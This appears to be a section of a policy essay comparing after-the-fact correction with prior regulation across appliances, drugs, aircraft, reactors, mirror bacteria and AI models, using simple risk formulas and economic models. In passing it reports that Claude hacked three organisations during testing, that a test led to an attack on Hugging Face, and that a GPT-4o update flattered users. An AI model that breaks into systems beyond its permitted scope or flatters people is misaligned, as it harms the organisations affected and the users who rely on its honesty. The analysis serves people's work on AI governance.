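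## When correction after the fact stops being adequate

Most AI laws now in force let a developer release a model first and leave officials to act later. Whether that is wise depends on the answers to the five questions that apply to any product, and those answers differ widely among the six technologies. The table splits AI models in two because a developer can switch off a hosted model but cannot retrieve published weights.

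| Technology | How large can one failure be? | How many failures before anyone acts? | How fast and fully can someone stop its use? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Can the injurer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household appliances | Usually one house | Often dozens | Over years, and often for only a fifth of the units in homes | Mostly, apart from deaths and injuries | Usually |
| Medicines | One patient, though thousands may take the same drug | From dozens to tens of thousands | Sales stop in days, but patients have already swallowed many doses | Rarely | Large firms usually can |
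| Airliners | A few hundred deaths | One or two crashes | Within days, for the whole fleet | No, but it stops growing | Usually |
| Nuclear reactors | A contaminated region | One, unless a precursor reveals the fault | Seconds for the chain reaction, much longer for the heat | Partly, over decades | Up to about $16 billion in the United States |
| Mirror bacteria (none exist yet) | Possibly many species worldwide | One escape may be enough | Probably never | No, and it could keep growing | No |
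| Hosted AI models | Unknown, with break-ins at several organisations so far | A few, or none if testers find the fault | Within hours | No, if attackers have already used the answers | Large developers can, up to a point |
| Open-weight AI models | Unknown | Much the same | Never fully | No, and copies stay in use | A small developer may not |

The AI entries on size are the weakest in the table because the worst feared outcomes are still forecasts. Size alone doesn't determine whether correction after the fact is adequate. One airliner can kill far more people than one dehumidifier, yet regulators correct faults in airliners better because they can ground the whole fleet.

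### Which failures a recall can prevent

A small formula shows how the answers combine. It is an illustration devised for this comparison, not a result from the literature.

Suppose that a fault comes to light only after k failures, and that λ more happen each year while the product stays in use. The manufacturer or regulator takes T years to act. A recall then removes a share r of the units, and people would have used them for another R years. The expected number of failures is

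N = k + λT + (1 − r)λR

and the expected loss is N times the average loss per failure. If each failure has a chance q of being unrecoverable, meaning too large for anyone to repair or pay for, the chance of at least one such failure is

1 − (1 − q)^N

The table applies this to dehumidifiers like Gree's and to the world's reactors.

| | Dehumidifiers | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Failures before anyone sees the fault (k) | 20 fires | 1 core-damage accident |
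| Failures a year (λ) | 120 | 0.04 |
| Delay (T) | 1.2 years | 1 year |
| Correction rate (r) | 20% | 90% |
| Years of use left (R) | 10 | 30 |
| The three terms | 20 + 144 + 960 | 1 + 0.04 + 0.12 |
| Expected failures (N) | 1,124 | 1.16 |
| Average loss | $42,000 | $60 billion |
| Expected loss | $47 million | $70 billion |
| Chance that one failure is unrecoverable (q) | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 |
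| Chance of at least one unrecoverable failure | 0.1% | 11.5% |

The inputs are rough. A rate of 120 fires a year gives about 470 fires by November 2016, close to the 450 that owners had reported by then, but it places too many before the recall. The reactor column is for 400 plants assumed to just meet the American limit on core damage. Its average loss is a round figure between the costs of Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and every large early release is treated as unrecoverable, which is pessimistic.

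The last term is the largest in the dehumidifier case, because 85% of the fires happen in machines that the recall misses. Raising the correction rate from 20% to 60% would prevent 480 fires, while acting a year sooner would prevent 120. A perfect and immediate recall would leave only the first 20 fires, which would cost $840,000.

For reactors, most of the loss comes from the first term, the accident that alerts regulators. Even a perfect correction after that accident would leave a loss of $60 billion and lower the chance of an unrecoverable accident only from 11.5% to 10%. Faster regulators and better repairs therefore cannot reduce the loss much.

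The formula treats the first k failures as certain to happen. But if 400 reactors together average 0.04 accidents a year, there is about a 30% chance that they would run for 30 years without one. A regulator who relied on correction might therefore avoid an accident for decades by luck, and would look sensible until one happened.

The expected loss also limits how much prevention is worth. The $47 million in property damage comes to about $19 for each of the 2.5 million dehumidifiers, so an approval process that added more than that to the price would cost more than all the damage it could prevent. The figure for reactors is about $174 million each, which would pay for a lot of flood protection but not for slow licensing. If a company has already spent $5 billion on an unfinished plant, a one-year delay costs it $250 million in interest at 5%.

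For other technologies, the harm is concentrated in other parts of the formula. Most of the harm from Vioxx came in the first two terms, before Merck withdrew the drug. A second 737 MAX crashed during the delay. A developer can shut off a hosted AI model for everyone within hours, so the remaining concern is mainly the first few failures. For an open-weight model, r is close to zero, so the last term hardly shrinks. Mirror bacteria do not fit the formula, because λ would rise as the survivors multiplied.

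Correction is therefore inadequate if the failures needed to reveal a fault do more harm than people can bear, or if too much of the product stays in use after the fault is known. It is also inadequate if q, the chance that any one failure is unrecoverable, is too high for the number of failures. To keep the chance of an unrecoverable failure below 1%, q must be below about 1 in 100 for a product that will fail once, and below about 1 in 100,000 for one that will fail a thousand times.

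### Why a good record can mislead

A regulator has to estimate these numbers from experience, but can learn little about rare accidents from a short accident-free record. If an accident has a chance p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without an accident, the regulator can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n.

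An airliner's systems would have to run for 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure to show that such failures happen less than once in a billion hours. Reactors would have to run for 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown to show that they meet the American limit of one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with several meltdowns.

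AI developers can run many more trials, but their models also get far more use. A model that behaves well in 1,000 tests might still misbehave in up to 3 of every 1,000 tasks, which at a million tasks a day would mean up to 3,000 failures. Anthropic had to review 141,000 test runs to find that Claude had hacked three organisations. If three runs were responsible, a random sample of 10,000 would have had about an 80% chance of missing all of them. The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use, which is hard to ensure for a system that people can use for almost any task.

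Records mislead about the size of losses too. Statisticians often describe heavy-tailed losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m / x)^a

where m is the smallest loss counted and a is an exponent. The smaller the exponent, the heavier the tail. If a is above 1, the mean loss is m × a/(a − 1).

If losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, the mean is 11 times the smallest loss, but about 93% of losses are below the mean and half are less than twice the smallest loss. A regulator who has seen ten accidents has about a 48% chance of having seen no loss as large as the mean. This is a problem for correction because the few failures that reveal a fault will usually be mild.

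If the exponent is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of the recorded losses tends to keep rising as more accidents happen. Wheatley and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.55 for nuclear accidents after 1980. Real losses have some upper limit, so the mean is finite, but its value depends on that limit, which nobody has observed. With an exponent of 0.55, raising a high limit tenfold makes the mean about 2.8 times as large.

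In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman examined how this affects cost-benefit analysis. He assumed that people learn about the scale of a danger from limited data, which leaves a heavy tail of terrible outcomes, and that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, the expected benefit of setting aside a little consumption for the future is infinite, so society should be willing to pay almost anything for protection. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". He concluded that the result of the analysis depends on how the analyst limits the worst case, which ordinary cost-benefit figures don't show. He did not recommend unlimited spending.

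William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions, when the tail is heavy enough and people's aversion to extreme poverty is strong enough. The same assumptions would require unlimited spending to avoid even a tiny chance of extinction, and nobody behaves that way. Nordhaus added that a climate catastrophe would require governments to keep failing to cut emissions even as evidence of the danger grew.

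Nordhaus is right that an infinite answer can't be used to set a budget. But his last point depends on people having time to correct their course. Weitzman's warning therefore matters most when harm is hardest to correct. Governments might have time to change course as the climate warms, but they would have much less if mirror bacteria escaped.

### When waiting is worth more than it costs

It can be worth postponing an irreversible decision even if its expected benefits exceed its costs. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of developing a wild area. They assumed that nobody can restore the area after it is developed, and that people will later know more about what it is worth. The planner can therefore correct the mistake of building too little, but not that of building too much. Arrow and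 Fisher concluded that the planner should count losing the option to preserve the area as a cost of building, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

For example, suppose that a new product brings benefits of 10 in each of two years. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it brings no benefit in the second year and does harm of 60 instead. If nobody can withdraw it, releasing it now is worth

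10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6

That is positive, so a simple calculation favours release. But if regulators will know after a year whether it is dangerous, they can wait and release it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The table compares the two choices under different assumptions.

| | Regulators can withdraw the product | Nobody can withdraw the product |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators learn of the danger just by waiting | Release now: 18. Wait: 8 | Release now: 6. Wait: 8 |
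| Regulators learn of the danger only from use | Release now: 18. Wait: 0 | Release now: 6. Wait: 0 |

Waiting is better only when nobody can withdraw the product and regulators will learn something in the meantime. If they can learn only from use, waiting achieves nothing. But if the possible harm were as large as 100, releasing a product that nobody could withdraw would be worth −2, and it would be best never to release it unless someone found a safe way to learn more. Mirror bacteria are in roughly this position.

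*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a technology, such as AI, that can spread through the whole economy. In its model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the technology will do more damage the more capable it has become. Society considers a disaster less likely the longer it goes without one.

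A sector should adopt the technology when its yearly gain exceeds

(yearly chance of disaster) × (chance that the sector cannot switch back) × (value of what it would then lose)

In one numerical example, a new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, so the yearly chance of a disaster starts at 1%. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to switch back, and the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The economy grows by 2% a year with the old technology. If the new one raises that to 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If no disaster has occurred by then, the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous would have fallen to about 3%.

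If the new technology raises growth to 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the possible damage also grows faster, and because a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie in the future. But if the damage in a sector would be smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth makes earlier adoption better.

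Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but officials rarely know enough to set one. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler rule can also improve on having no regulation. It keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves adoption in other sectors up to firms.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are no basis for a timetable because they depend on an assumed amount of damage. The model also assumes that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology, though Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help them learn. Gans (2024) develops that objection. As Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) summarise the argument in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, learning from use can justify faster adoption, provided it is reversible.

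Experience with the other technologies partly supports each side. Nobody could have discovered Vioxx's effect on the heart without giving the drug to patients. But engineers at TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could flood the Fukushima plant before one did. A government can therefore best justify a delay if it can say what people will learn during it and who will do the work.

### Testing in stages

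A regulator has options between unrestricted release and an indefinite wait. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that is tested before sale and yields more evidence afterwards. The regulator starts with an estimate of the chance that the product is good. The product goes on sale if tests raise this estimate above one threshold, and the project ends if they lower it below another. Enough bad news after release leads to the product's withdrawal.

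The best mix of controls depends on how much a good product benefits people beyond what the firm earns from it. If there is no such benefit, making the firm pay for all the harm is enough alone, because the firm gains and loses exactly what society does. If the benefit is moderate, the regulator should use both liability and standards for approval and withdrawal. If it is very large, as with a vaccine, liability would discourage the firm from even testing the product, so the regulator should drop liability and be fairly lenient about approval.

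Henry and colleagues acknowledge that this argument for leniency is weaker if a government can pay for some of the testing. They describe American aircraft certification as lenient in practice, relying heavily on liability to keep aircraft safe. The 737 MAX had passed this certification, and the prospect of lawsuits did not lead Boeing to give its flight-control software a second sensor.

Henry and colleagues' main model assumes that bad news arrives gradually. In an appendix, they consider a product whose harm comes as one sudden event. In that case, everyone grows more confident in the product until the event happens, so nobody withdraws it beforehand. Only approval and liability can then help prevent the event. The model sets no limit on what a firm can pay, but if a firm could cause far more harm than it could pay for, liability is weak too, and prevention depends mostly on approval.

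Gans, in a separate working paper, finds that liability and other controls applied after the fact work better than prior restrictions in many scenarios. This is plausible for harms such as faulty credit decisions, which come to light in court and which a bank can afford to compensate. It would not hold for a disaster that bankrupts the developer, for the reasons Shavell gives in his work on judgment-proof firms.

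Guerreiro and colleagues argue that making developers pay may also fail when they have the money, because a developer may be more optimistic than the public. Suppose a model would earn $50 million, and society expects it to do $100 million of harm while its developer expects only $10 million. A tax equal to the actual harm would not stop the release, because the developer expects to pay $10 million and keep $40 million.

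The government could tax the developer in advance for the expected harm, which would stop a harmful full release but would not reliably produce the right amount of testing. To set the tax correctly, officials would need to know how optimistic the developer is, and a developer can lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

The proposed solution is to regulate in two stages. If the possible harm is small, the regulator allows release at once. Otherwise it requires a limited trial, sets the number of users, and uses the results to decide whether to approve the product or withdraw it. In the model this achieves the best possible outcome, as judged by society's estimate of the risk, so the policy will be too cautious if the public overestimates the risk and too lax if the public underestimates it. Financial regulators already do something similar. Britain's began letting firms try new products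 on small groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since copied it.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first stage is reversible and that a withdrawn model does no further harm. A trial of a hosted chatbot comes close to meeting these assumptions. OpenAI, for example, quickly reversed an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A trial of open weights does not meet them, because one participant could share copies with everyone. The approach also fails if the trial itself can do serious harm, as the test that led to the Hugging Face attack did. A staged system therefore needs to limit what a model can reach during testing as well as how many people can use it.

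### The dispute over trial and error

The economic models leave open whether people can ever manage a dangerous technology without making mistakes. Engineers traditionally learned from mistakes by building something, seeing how it failed and improving it. In *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1974), Wolf Häfele, a physicist who had led West Germany's work on fast-breeder reactors, argued that they could not do this with reactors, because the worst accident would be too large to serve as an experiment. They had to divide the problem into parts, test each one and calculate how the whole would behave. Experience could never fully confirm such a calculation. Häfele still supported nuclear power, and thought society would have to learn to live with such risks.

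The nuclear record supports Häfele's doubts about risk calculations better than his claim that the industry could not rely on trial and error. Lewis and colleagues found that the calculations were much less certain than they seemed. But the industry did have meltdowns, and it learned from them. Although the errors were very expensive, the countries involved survived them, and many went on using nuclear power.

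In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the argument to disasters that would kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. After such a disaster, either nobody would be left to learn from the error or nobody could recover from it. He concluded that a reactive approach is unworkable and that people must foresee these dangers and act before they have proof.

If a technology could do this, Bostrom's conclusion is hard to avoid. But without evidence of a mechanism, his argument is little help in deciding which technologies could. Scientists have partly tested such a mechanism for mirror bacteria, but for AI the step from unauthorised actions to extinction remains a forecast. His argument is also compatible with learning from smaller failures, such as the near misses that nuclear regulators study.

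In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error. He criticised the demand for "trial without error", under which nobody may try a thing until someone has shown that it will do no harm. He argued that people usually discover dangers by using things, so this rule prevents them from learning how to be safer. It also deprives them of the new technology's own safety benefits. Money spent on a danger that never appears cannot be spent on one that nobody expected. Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover, and thought that societies gain it by growing richer and more knowledgeable.

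The harms of prevention described earlier support Wildavsky. American patients waited for useful drugs after 1962, and closing Germany's reactors led to deaths from coal smoke. He also accepted that prevention makes sense when people understand a danger well and know what to do about it. By that test, TEPCO should have protected its generators.

His test works badly for mirror bacteria. Scientists understand the danger poorly, which by his reasoning favours resilience. But resilience requires some means of recovery, and nobody knows how to remove such bacteria from soil and oceans. The test depends only on how much people know about a danger, but they also need to consider whether they could recover from it.

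The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come fast. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, notes that they count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences where attacks do harm, such as computer networks and disease surveillance, than try to keep powerful models in a few hands. They argue that restricting models would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of control.

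If AI spreads slowly, regulators will have more time to notice faults while few people depend on it. Better defences would help however fast it spreads. A bank that repairs its software is safer from both human hackers and AI agents, and stays safer after someone publishes a model's weights. But slow adoption does not protect anyone from a model that is still in the laboratory. Some targets also lack a good defence. Operators can patch a power grid's software, but an engineered disease could spread before anyone had a vaccine.

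Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse took a position between the two sides in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), a study of how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering and threats to the atmosphere. They found that regulators had often avoided the worst outcomes through a more careful form of trial and error. Regulators began with precautions against the worst case, tested the most important uncertainties, watched for early errors, and tightened or relaxed the rules as they learned.

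Genetic engineering is the best example of caution before harm occurs. Scientists paused some experiments in 1974 because they feared creating dangerous microbes. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued strict containment rules. The agency began relaxing them in the late 1970s, after researchers had worked with weakened bacteria in secure laboratories and the feared harms had not appeared. The early caution delayed some research but did not stop the field.

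This approach answers much of Wildavsky's criticism, because people still experiment, and much of Bostrom's, because they do it behind barriers. The experiments must be small enough for people to survive a failure and similar enough to the real thing to be informative. Research on single mirror molecules meets that standard, but an experiment with a living mirror bacterium would not. AI developers can test a model on isolated computers, provided the isolation holds. The rules must also be relaxed when the evidence supports it, or temporary caution becomes a permanent ban that nobody has justified.

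### Hazards that nobody has imagined

A more practical objection to prevention is that regulators cannot screen for a danger they do not understand. *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that managers must be able to define a harm, detect it and design something that prevents it at a reasonable cost. Even the developers of large language models do not know why a model gives a particular answer, and customers use these models in ways nobody planned. A risk assessment will therefore mainly cover problems people have already encountered.

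Carpenter had earlier suggested that experts should think through possible AI disasters even when they cannot estimate the odds. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) turns that suggestion into a regular procedure, partly to counter the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can happen that is worse than what has already happened.

One group would write detailed scenarios of possible disasters. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each, and the two groups would repeat the exercise regularly. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, in a scenario that specifies the street corner and wind direction.

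The separation matters because people who invent a frightening story may overrate its chances. An underwriter who has to estimate the probability of every step might find that the story requires several unlikely events in a row, so the exercise can reduce fear as well as complacency. But it cannot supply missing data, and two careful underwriters could still disagree by a factor of a hundred. Its most reliable product is probably the list of scenarios, which testers can use to decide what to look for.

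A regulator who has not imagined a harm will also be slow to recognise it after release, as happened with Vioxx. Ignorance of possible harms therefore supports relying on correction only if the first harms will be visible and bearable.

Some forms of prevention work even when nobody has foreseen the exact failure. The containment building at Three Mile Island worked even though regulators had been preparing mainly for a different kind of accident. Similarly, a developer who keeps a model's weights private can still switch the model off when it behaves in a way no tester had thought of. Limiting what an agent can reach during a test also protects against unforeseen behavior. Such barriers are cruder than a test for a known fault, and they also inconvenience the makers and users of harmless products.

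Regulators sometimes ban a product without proof that it is harmful. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus find that when officials cannot investigate a product until it is on the market, such bans are efficient only if the expected harm is very large. For moderate risks, a regulator that cares more about consumers than about profits will ban too much, so the law should require proof of harm before a ban.

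In their model, rules that lead the regulator to make good decisions can also leave firms with no reason to look for dangers themselves. If a product stays on sale while its harm is unknown, a firm that finds evidence of harm gains nothing and is fined. Gree's managers understood this when they resisted having their dehumidifiers tested. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that a government that wants firms to investigate may have to reward them for it, even if the regulator then makes somewhat worse decisions. One way is to threaten a ban that a firm can avoid by producing evidence. Requiring approval before sale gives firms a direct reason to investigate, because they cannot sell the product until they have done so.

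The AEI post accepts that a government should block a technology, instead of managing its risks, once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. Household appliances almost never reach that point, because investigators learn from each fire and the damage is limited. But when a technology's first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it, that point comes before the first release, and in some cases before anyone builds it.
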